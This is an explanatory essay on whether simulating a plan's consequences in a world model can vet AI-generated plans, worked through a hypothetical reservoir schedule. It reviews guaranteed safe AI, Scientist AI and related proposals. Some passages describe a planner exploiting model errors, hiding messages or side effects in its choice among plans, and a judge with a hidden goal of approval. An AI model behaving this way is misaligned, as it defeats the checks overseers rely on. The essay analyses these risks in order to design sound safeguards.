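# Can simulated consequences be trusted to vet consequential AI plans?

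## What it means to check a plan by simulating its consequences

Vetting a plan by simulation means running it in a model of the world before anyone carries it out, and approving it only if the simulated consequences are acceptable. The practice is older than AI. According to *HydroAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents in hydrology, reservoir releases and hydropower bids already rely on numerical models of how rain turns into river flow. Applying the same kind of check to plans written by AI systems is a newer idea. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", for instance, want AI systems to come with safety guarantees that hold relative to an explicit model of the world.

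People now give AI systems long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November for the independent evaluator METR that the abilities AI research draws on are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. In August 2025, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, of about 2 hours and 17 minutes (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. These figures measure task difficulty and don't show that an AI system can be trusted to manage a river.

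### The parts of the procedure

River management is a good test case. Suppose an operator runs a chain of reservoirs above several towns and asks an AI system for a new yearly schedule of water releases. The system proposes holding more water before the wet season so that the operator can sell more power. Fuller reservoirs push water through the turbines at higher pressure and leave more water for generating power when prices are high. But reservoirs need empty space to catch floodwater, and the new schedule leaves less of it. So before adopting the schedule, the operator runs it through a flood model to see what would happen to the towns.

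Parts of this scenario already exist. International Water Power's *Mid-Columbia hydropower coordination could increase generation and revenues, modelling finds* (2026) reports modelling which found that coordinating seven hydropower plants on the Columbia River in Washington State could raise both generation and revenue. Li and Du's *Research on the Construction of a Flood Control Four-Forecast Application System* describes a flood-control system from China's Yellow River authority that builds simulation and contingency planning around AI agents.

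In the hypothetical case, the AI system is the planner, which proposes a schedule. The flood model is the world model, a model that predicts what happens next in an environment after a given action. A judge, which may be a person, a second AI system or a formula, then scores the prediction. Finally, a rule such as "refuse any schedule that causes more simulated flood damage than the current one" turns the score into a verdict.

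The technical vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Zhu (2026) defines it in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The state is everything about the river at one moment that affects what comes next, including reservoir levels, soil moisture and water already on its way downstream. An action is what the operator does in one step, such as releasing a certain volume of water today. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state, written p(next state | state, action). The operator never sees the whole state, only observations such as gauge readings, so the simulation has to start from a guess about the rest.

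A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "Release more when the forecast shows a storm." A fixed schedule is a very simple policy, with the same release on 3 November whatever the weather.

A rollout is one simulated run of the plan from start to end. The model predicts tomorrow from today, then the day after from its own prediction of tomorrow, and so on for a year of 365 daily steps. Errors can accumulate because each prediction after the first depends on the one before. A single rollout covers only one possible year of weather, so the operator would run thousands.

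The usual method scores a rollout by giving each step a number called the reward (here, the day's power revenue) and adding up the rewards over the horizon, the number of steps the simulation covers. Often a discount factor shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a loss 200 days away counts for about 13% of its size. The effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still count, is 1/(1 − discount factor), or 100 days here. Discounting alone would make a schedule that fills the reservoirs in summer and floods a town in February look better than it is.

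A second problem with adding up consequences is that if flood damage enters the same sum as revenue, enough revenue can outweigh the flooding of a town. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, gives safety cost its own variable, separate from reward, so that a rule can limit harm no matter how much revenue a plan brings in.

Accurate predictions improve a plan only if they are used well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose at each step between trying an action in a simulator and taking it for real. Their illustration is an agent in a locked room that can try to break down a reinforced door or crawl through an air vent, neither of which can be undone. It simulates both, learns that the door won't break, and takes the vent. In the experiments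 on games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, yet most models did slightly worse on average with it than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases. The models were of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 generation, and newer ones may do better. A vetting rule can make simulation mandatory, but someone still has to choose the right thing to simulate and interpret the result correctly.

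### Hand-built and learned models

A hand-built model is a world model whose equations or rules people wrote down. For the usual flood model, for example, hydrologists write equations for how rain soaks into soil, runs off and moves downstream, then adjust the constants until the output matches past streamflow at a gauge. *HydroAgent* estimates that this adjustment takes hours to days of expert attention per gauge, and proposes a small AI agent to do it. Hand-built models can therefore still depend on data, and may soon depend on AI too.

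A learned world model is trained on data, without anyone writing equations for the river. *AIFL* (2026) describes a learned model of river flow from the European weather centre ECMWF, trained on historical data and real weather forecasts. A flow forecaster counts as a world model here only if it takes the operator's releases as an input. In robotics, a learned world model typically takes a camera image and a proposed movement and generates video of what would follow.

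Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can include explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on what its training data covered and how well it generalizes beyond that data. This difference matters for vetting because an engineer can look up whether a flood model assumes that the levees hold, but can't find that assumption in a neural network's weights. The hand-built model is therefore easier to challenge, though not necessarily more accurate.

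### Planning, training and evaluating

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of world models: planning, training and evaluation. In planning, a search procedure uses the model to compare many candidate actions and picks the best. In training, a policy practises on simulated runs and may never use the model again. Vetting is a kind of evaluation, in which the model only supplies evidence about what a given plan or policy would do.

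A world model can work well for planning or for training a policy and still be bad at vetting plans. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on judging robot policies, warns that a world model's success in other roles does not directly show that it is a reliable evaluator. One reason is that the other roles allow errors to be caught. Zhu describes a standard planning method, model predictive control, which plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again, so each observation can correct small errors in the model's predictions. A policy trained in simulation can still be tested in the real world before anyone relies on it. Approving a year's reservoir schedule has neither safeguard, unless the operator keeps monitoring the results and is willing to abandon the schedule partway through.

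Some evaluations need a more accurate model than others. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes WorldEval, a system that ranks robot policies entirely inside a learned model. A ranking can be correct even when the model makes large errors. A flood model that predicts half the actual damage from every flood would still put the schedules in the right order, but it could pass a disastrous one, because the approval rule depends on how bad the damage is.

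### Why not just try it?

A plan is consequential when it is large, hard to reverse and affects many people. Trial and error usually works better than simulation for small plans, since reality has no modelling errors, but it fails for consequential ones. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, compared public planning with chess and mathematics, where a person can make repeated attempts without consequences for anyone else. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then undo it. Large public works, they wrote, are "effectively irreversible". Zhu lists the same problems for robots: real trials are slow and expensive, they can break things, and often nobody can restore the world to its earlier state.

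A simulator is meant to let the planner try out plans without real consequences, as the chess player can. This would be useful on the hypothetical river because real trials there would be poor evidence even if the towns agreed to them. If the new schedule caused a catastrophe in one year out of a hundred, a ten-year trial would pass without one about 90% of the time.

Real operators combine simulation with real-world testing. Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in California, ran on a manual from 1959 with minor revisions in 1986, and engineers wanted to let weather forecasts guide its releases. PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* recounts that they compared four such options with existing operations on 16 metrics, and that good results in that comparison led the US Army Corps of Engineers to permit departures from the manual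 as a real-world test. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) notes that it does not cover every Corps requirement for changing the manual. The change eventually came, and it was the first to the flood-control schedule in the dam's 66 years, according to UC San Diego's *New forecast informed decision making tool implemented at Lake Mendocino*. This procedure is much slower and more careful than approving a plan straight after simulating it, but a few real winters still mostly test the plan against ordinary weather.

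### False passes and false refusals

A check can go wrong by approving a plan that would in reality do unacceptable harm (a false pass) or by rejecting a plan that would have been fine (a false refusal).

False refusals cost money. PreventionWeb puts the benefits of the Lake Mendocino change at $9.4 million a year, which would have been lost if a check had wrongly blocked it. Refusing can also be dangerous if the rejected plan would have lowered flood risk. But an operator who wrongly refuses a plan can usually approve it the next year, while wrongly approving one could let a flood destroy a town, which can't be undone.

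The larger the damage from a harmful plan is relative to the gain from a harmless one, the more reliable the check must be. Suppose the hypothetical schedule earns an extra $10 million if it is harmless and causes $5 billion of damage if it is not. Let p be the chance that a plan is harmful even though it passed. Approval beats refusal on average only if p × $5 billion is less than (1 − p) × $10 million, which means p must be below about 1 in 500.

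Now suppose that 1 in 100 of the schedules reaching the check is harmful, and that all the harmless ones pass. If the simulation catches 90% of the harmful schedules, about 1 in 1,000 of the schedules that pass is harmful, and the operator can go ahead. If it catches 70%, the figure is about 1 in 330, and the operator should refuse even the schedules that pass. The break-even catch rate is about 80%, and below it the simulation's result should not affect the operator's decision.

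These numbers are invented, and the 1 in 100 is the least reliable because it depends on the planner. A planner that searches harder for profitable schedules may well find more dangerous ones.

### The argument for trusting a pass

To conclude that a plan is probably safe to carry out because it passed a simulation, we need reason to believe that the simulation catches enough of the harmful plans. This argument needs five premises.

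1. The model's past accuracy carries over to this plan. Perhaps the flood model has matched the river for thirty years. It did so under the old schedule, and the new one holds the reservoirs at levels they have never had at that time of year.

2. The model measures harm on the right scale. Some equation has to turn metres of floodwater into a loss, and if the loss in it grows too slowly with depth, a ruined town looks like a bad season. Economists have fought over this for decades with integrated assessment models, which join the climate and the economy to compare climate policies. Rittel and Webber would have doubted that a single right scale exists, since they held that a plural society has no undisputed public good.

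3. The model counts rare disasters. If the simulated weather only reshuffles the last forty years, a storm worse than any in those years never arrives, however many rollouts the operator pays for.

4. The judge can see the harm in what the model reports. A model that reports river levels and revenue has no column for water seeping under a levee. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model's internal summary of events can be good enough to predict reward and still lack the variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

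5. The plan was not selected for the model's errors. A planner that tries a million schedules against the flood model will tend to return one about which the model is too optimistic. This is model exploitation, an optimizer's preference for plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

If one of these premises is false, the plan may still be safe, but the operator has lost the reason for thinking so. If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, all five would be true only 59% of the time. The premises are not independent, though. A search that finds a schedule the model overrates is also likely to push the reservoirs into conditions where the model has no track record, so a planner that makes premise 5 false will often make premise 1 false as well.

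## Proposals to vet AI plans in a world model

Several research groups want to check an AI system's plans in a world model before the system acts. They differ over who should build the model, what the check should look for, what counts as a pass and what should happen after a plan passes. Guaranteed safe AI, the most demanding proposal, requires a proof that a plan is acceptable according to the model. At the other extreme, some web-browsing AI agents already use a language model to predict what a click will do before they make it.

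### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) starts from the limits of testing. Testers can find unsafe behaviour in an AI system, but they can't show that none is left. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Failure rates measured in use can also go out of date. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without anyone having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, which would make that estimate unreliable.

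The 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want a guarantee with a number attached. Their design has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

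In the hypothetical river example, the specification might be "the chance that any town floods this year is below 1 in 1,000". The verifier would be a program that uses the flood model to try to prove that the proposed schedule meets this specification. The planner can stay a black box, because checking the proof doesn't require understanding how the planner came up with the schedule.

A world model usually gives a single probability for each possible next state, but under the formal definition here it may return a set of probability distributions. A hydrologist who doesn't know whether a soaked hillside sheds 60% or 90% of the rain can put the full range into the model instead of picking a number. The authors suggest treating human behavior the same way. The model lists the ways each person might behave, and the verifier has to validate the plan against all of them.

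The specification is a function φ that takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood. The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and the policy passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set that range through collective deliberation. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000". Once a planner has met that limit, it gains nothing more from the specification by searching further. A goal like "make the region as prosperous as possible" can never be fully met, so the planner would always have an incentive to search for plans that exploit the wording.

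### How rigorous each part has to be

The three components can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. For world models the levels are:

- Level 0: no explicit model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned system that generates causal models, which people can test by checking whether it takes accepted scientific models seriously.
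- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are faithful simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Specifications run from Level 0 (none) to Level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. A panel of human judges counts as Level 1, a rule in plain English that an AI system interprets as Level 2, and a hand-written formal rule about one narrow property as Level 3. Verifiers go up to Level 10. The low levels are kinds of testing, Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and Level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read. The authors think strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

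The river operator's check is uneven by these standards. An expert-audited flood model with a written damage limit would reach about Level 3 on the first two scales. But running thousands of random weather years is still a form of testing, which falls far short of Level 8. A proof would cover every year the model allows, including bad years that were not among the random runs.

The worked examples vary widely in how hard the world model is to build. For an AI system that translates code from C into Rust, the model only has to describe the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. For a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes, with a proof that they stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems, the model has to describe the climate under interventions that nobody has ever carried out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an adequate model by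 hand when an AI system deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In those cases they would use machine learning to produce the model, though they warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### What the proof covers

A proof that a plan is safe in a world model applies to the real world only where the model is accurate. If a levee fails at a water level where the flood model predicts it will hold, the town floods even though the proof is valid.

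Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to extend a guarantee from the model to reality. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the flood model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day. Over a year of 365 steps, the plan is then guaranteed only about a 69% chance of meeting its specification. Guaranteeing 99% would require a daily chance of error below about 1 in 36,000. These percentages are minimums, because most errors in the model would not cause a flood. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the river under the conditions this schedule creates, because no proof inside the model can supply it.

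For this reason, the proposal calls for the operator to keep monitoring the system after it passes, watching for signs that the model is wrong. If they appear, a simpler backup system would take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car or a dam would itself be dangerous. Approval would also last only for a limited period, after which the system must pass again or shut down.

A more detailed version of this idea needs a proof covering only the next couple of steps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes pairing an advanced controller with a cautious one. The verifier only has to show that the system will remain in a state from which the cautious controller could still bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe for a whole year. On the river, the verifier would check each day whether today's and tomorrow's releases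 leave enough empty space for the old rules to cope. If they don't, the old rules take over at once.

That is much easier to prove than the safety of a year's schedule, and it catches some of the model's errors as the plan proceeds. But it requires a way to recover. A reservoir operator can usually recover unless a large storm arrives when the reservoir is full. A city can't undo building a freeway through a neighbourhood, so such a plan still needs a guarantee covering its whole life.

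Ammann also considers a planner that hides a message or a dangerous side effect in its choice among several acceptable plans. She would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The planner could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few real planning problems have a single acceptable answer, and a commenter on the post asked what share of economically valuable work would remain possible under this restriction. Ammann allows a weaker version, which limits how much information the choice can carry.

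### Can anyone write the model?

Critics mostly accept the logic of guaranteed safe AI but doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't come with complete sets of rules. He cites the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars as an example of what formal verification does well. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software had none of the internal bugs the tool checked for. The proof didn't cover the parachute or the Martian weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

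Dickson's harder example is the check proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a machine won't synthesise dangerous genetic sequences. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and researchers would also need measurements of the particular body they were simulating. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the request to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

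Part of the disagreement is about what the proposal would guarantee. Dickson takes its supporters to want proof of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, replied that a specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is a measurable limit on harm. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't help the operator much, because a guarantee of "below 1 in 1,000" depends on the flood model just as heavily as a guarantee of "never" does.

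Ammann's better reply is that a model can be true without being precise. A model that only puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that the machine won't reach 60. Verification researchers call this a sound overapproximation, a model whose range of possible outcomes is wide enough to include whatever really happens. Applied to viruses, this approach removes the need to simulate a body. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too.

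So a conservative model produces fewer false passes but more false refusals. How conservative it can usefully be depends on how much is unknown. Suppose the hydrologists include every physically possible storm in their flood model. The new schedule would fail, but the old one probably would too, along with every other schedule that stores water. To get a useful answer, they have to rule out some storms, and each exclusion is an assumption that could prove wrong. Calling the model "sound" assumes that the real river will stay within the model's range, which has to be checked against evidence.

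Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if AI is capable enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to build an adequate world model. They reason that the most worrying systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which no system can do in a world too complex to predict. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner can succeed by watching what happens and correcting itself, while a check made in advance has to be right the first time. A planner also only needs to predict what matters to its goal. For example, a dam controller can be excellent at making money without modeling seepage under a levee.

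They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a real advantage of a hand-built model, but Dickson's last objection limits it, because a proof about a machine is useful only if the actual machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which might work for a computer chip, but someone would still have to inspect the concrete of a seventy-year-old dam.

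Ammann considers the method best suited to fields with solid science behind them and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she excludes AI systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. One commenter, who had turned down co-authorship of the original paper, was frustrated that supporters point to closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. The same commenter called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this was unfair because the paper had come out less than a year earlier.

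In a comment on the post, Stephen Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, suggested a way to avoid modelling the biology. A biosafety board would list permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper (a device between the AI system and the synthesis machine) would reject everything else. This looks far more achievable than modelling infection, but the gatekeeper would only enforce a judgement the board had already made, not predict consequences.

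Dickson's argument is more convincing for the open world, because nobody has produced a formal model of an economy or a human population that would support a guarantee about a large plan. Ammann's reply holds for bounded systems where experts can defend the range of possible behaviour. A chain of reservoirs is a borderline case because the physics of water in a channel is well understood, but the weather is chaotic and the damage depends partly on whether people evacuate when told to.

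### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI was supposed to provide the demonstration that critics asked for. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, under David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author. The original plan was to use advanced AI in real industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

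ARIA has since changed this plan twice. First it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the programme needed without its help, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth selecting. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

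Then ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to show a safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense only if developers might hold back their riskiest models, and ARIA concluded from events that they would not. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. First-round projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

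Nora Ammann, who wrote the reply to critics, now runs the programme, which ends in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan published in May, Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still hopes that the tools, as they mature, will be used in energy, transport and water systems, including in planning software whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model.

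The stated reasons for the change do not include a failure of world models, but the change postpones the test that matters most for plan vetting. Formal proof is easiest in software, because software is already symbolic. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration, would be valuable but would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a river well enough. For scientific fields such as climate, epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann's plan suggests that the goal may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", but a perfectly consistent flood model can still misrepresent the river.

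According to the plan, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to read and approve. In 2024, Dickson similarly predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with the modelling that comes before them.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a project of Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is based on the idea that if nobody can write the world model by hand, a machine might be able to learn it and report honestly what it has learned. Its central component is a predictor that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that Scientist AI would vet another AI system's proposed actions by estimating whether they are likely to cause harm and rejecting those that are.

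*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, sets out the mathematics. The predictor starts with a prior P₀, the initial probabilities over which statements are true together, and updates it on a dataset Dₙ of n examples to get the posterior Pₙ. Given a statement y and a context x, the predictor returns Q(y | x), its approximation of Pₙ(y | x). In the river example, x would describe the schedule and the state of the reservoirs, and y would be "a town floods this year". The answer is meant to depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the answer's own effects.

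Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor impartial. First, the data distinguish "someone claimed that the levee is sound" from "the levee is sound", so the predictor can learn from what people write without adopting their opinions or aims. Second, the training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance. A predictor that gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to shade its flood estimates, as one with a stake in the power company's revenue might.

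A separate layer of ordinary software uses the predictions to decide whether to allow an action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before allowing it, the software queries the predictor for the likely benefits and harms and for its uncertainty, then compares the answers with preset thresholds. The software can also withhold an answer. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent controls so that the decision doesn't rest on the predictor alone.

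A plan passes here if its estimated probability of harm is below the threshold, and no proof is required. Dalrymple and colleagues put this kind of model at Level 2 of their scale if it works, and higher if it passes further checks. The predictor also does not have to produce a day-by-day rollout that an engineer could inspect. In the reservoir example, approval was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 500, so the predictor would need to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance for an untried schedule. Testing that ability against real outcomes would require carrying out thousands of plans with similar ratings.

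LawZero's safety argument doesn't address this problem. Its central result, summarised in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many answers and the training does nothing to encourage it. LawZero acknowledges that the argument leaves out several risks, including deliberate misuse, larger agents built on top of the predictor, and one-off honest mistakes. Scientist AI could therefore judge a plan honestly but still be wrong about the levee and give the plan a false pass.

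Honesty would still matter a lot, since a judge with a hidden goal of getting the plan approved could defeat any threshold. It is unsettled whether LawZero can build such a predictor at the level of the best current AI. In his introduction to an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, Wiblin reports critics' concerns that the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper and that it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio's team is now also working on turning the predictor into an agent, which the safety argument doesn't yet cover.

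### Guardrails inside the planner

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which vetting is part of planning. An agent learns a world model from observation, mostly video. The model predicts an abstract summary of the next state rather than every pixel, leaving out unpredictable detail such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. To choose its actions, the agent runs an imagined sequence of them through the model and adds up a penalty for the predicted states. It then adjusts the actions to minimize the total.

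Some of these costs describe the task, while the designers fix others so that learning can't change them. In later talks LeCun called the fixed safety costs guardrail objectives. For example, a household robot might have one that assigns a very high cost to moving fast near a person while holding a knife. He argues that such a system is safer than a language model trained to behave well, because it can't produce an action without first minimising these costs.

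The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they work only as well as the model. If the model fails to predict that a child will run into the kitchen, the cost of moving the knife stays low. LeCun's design also has no independent check. In the reservoir example, the flood model evaluates a schedule after the planner proposes it. In LeCun's design, the search uses the model and the guardrails from the start, so every plan it returns already scores well under both. Model exploitation is most likely under these conditions. A large enough gain can also outweigh a guardrail that is just one more term in the sum of costs, as it can outweigh flood damage added to revenue.

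After a plan passes, the agent acts and then replans, as in model predictive control. Replanning suits a robot tidying a kitchen but gives much less protection when the first action is signing a contract.

### Text world models for language agents

Agents built on language models already do a rough version of this vetting. A language model is trained on so many descriptions of websites, shops and software that it can often predict what an action will lead to, and that prediction can serve as a simulation in plain text. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Yu Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, WebDreamer, which a user might ask to buy the cheapest 512-gigabyte disk in an online shop.

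1. The agent looks at the page and lists a few promising actions, such as opening the electronics category or typing "disk" into the search box.
2. For each action, a language model describes in words how the page would change.
3. The model imagines a next action on that imagined page, predicts its result, and continues for a small number of steps.
4. A language model scores each imagined sequence by how far it seems to advance the task.
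5. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence on the real site, looks at the new page and starts again.

The alternative, exploring by actually clicking and then going back, works on a test site but not on a live one, where a click may place an order. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer did substantially better than an agent that only reacted to each page. In test environments, WebDreamer was competitive with real exploration and four to five times as efficient.

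In WebDreamer, the text model compares candidate actions. It can also screen a single action by predicting the result, so that the agent goes ahead only if the prediction looks acceptable. *From Word to World*, a 2025 study of language models trained to predict what happens in text environments, found that checking actions this way improved agents' performance, though the benefit depended on how much of the environment's behaviour the training had covered. However, Qian and colleagues found that agents don't always use a simulator well. Roboticists similarly test robot policies in video models.

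These systems rank near the bottom of the scales used in guaranteed safe AI. Their simulator is a black box, another black box interprets their plain-English goal, and they offer no guarantee. Often one language model proposes the action, predicts its result and scores the prediction, so missing information can affect all three steps. If the model lacks the information that a shop charges the card as soon as the customer presses "Continue", it will propose pressing the button, predict a page for reviewing the order, and give the plan a high score.

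## Whether a model's past accuracy carries over to a new plan

Under the first premise, the flood model's thirty-year record is evidence about a schedule nobody has run. Earth scientists have debated this kind of inference in models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste. Economists have debated a harder case, in which a plan changes people's behavior and so makes the older data misleading.

### Verification, validation and adequacy for purpose

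Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. A hydrologist might give the flood model a problem with a known answer, such as water running down a straight, even channel, and see whether the program finds it. Validation checks whether the output matches the real world, for instance whether the model reproduces the water levels that gauges recorded in past winters. Validation needs real-world observations and verification doesn't, as Pras Pathmanathan, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, explains in the FDA webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). So a flood model could pass verification even if every levee in it were a metre too high.

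Neither check settles whether an operator should rely on the model for a particular decision. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker asks whether a model is adequate for the user's purpose. In her weaker sense, a model is adequate if using it on one occasion achieves the goal, even if it would often fail on others. In her stronger sense, it is adequate if certain users, applying it in a certain way under certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the goal each time. In one of her examples, US hurricane forecasters use a model to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level at particular points on the coast within 48 hours, and the circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's.

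Vetting needs the stronger sense, because an operator who approves plans by simulation will do so repeatedly. The purpose also has to be specific enough to test. A hydrologist could look for evidence on whether a model separates the schedules that would flood a town from those that wouldn't, with the reservoirs up to 95% full in October, but "predict the river" is too vague.

### How a wrong model can match the data

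*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. The paper used "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which is much more than checking its code. It challenged the US Department of Energy, which defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world" at a time when the government was considering a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

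They argue that a claim can be proved true only in a closed system, where every component has been established independently and nothing outside can interfere. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," but when it rains she is out because her mother has died. She described her plans honestly but left something out. Models of nature always leave something out too. A groundwater model, for example, needs a figure for how easily water passes through the rock in each block of its grid. The blocks can be kilometres wide, while the measurements come from much smaller samples. Getting every figure exactly right, they note, would mean digging up the whole region.

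A model may be wrong even if its predictions come true, because different models can produce the same output and errors inside one model can cancel out.

Cancelling errors are especially dangerous when the plan is new. Suppose a storm brings 100 million cubic metres of water into the reservoirs, but the flood model estimates 80 million. The model also counts only two-thirds of the reservoirs' empty space. Under the old schedule, they have room for 60 million cubic metres and the model counts 40 million. So 40 million goes downstream both in the model and in reality, and the gauge records for storms of this size match the model perfectly, which gives the operator no sign of either error. The new schedule halves the empty space to 30 million, of which the model counts 20 million. The model now predicts that 60 million cubic metres will flow towards the towns, but the real amount is 70 million.

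The usual defence is to hold back some of the data, as hydrologists do when they tune a model on one part of the record and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually does badly on the test, and the modellers then adjust it again. The held-back data become part of the tuning, so the modellers have forced the final good fit.

A post-audit is a more demanding test, in which researchers compare a model's predictions with what had happened years later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits of hydrological models, none of which had predicted accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system, or it had changed in a way they hadn't anticipated. In several cases they had tuned the model on a record too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five models from before 1993 are too small and old a sample to give a failure rate for today's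 flood models. But people had described models like these as validated, and a vetting procedure would rely on that status.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the matches between predictions and observations, the more likely it is that the model represents the system well. Thirty similar winters therefore provide less support than thirty varied ones. The operator might learn more about the new schedule from a drought, a sudden snowmelt and a year when a broken gate kept one reservoir unusually full than from twenty ordinary years.

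### Good enough for a stated use

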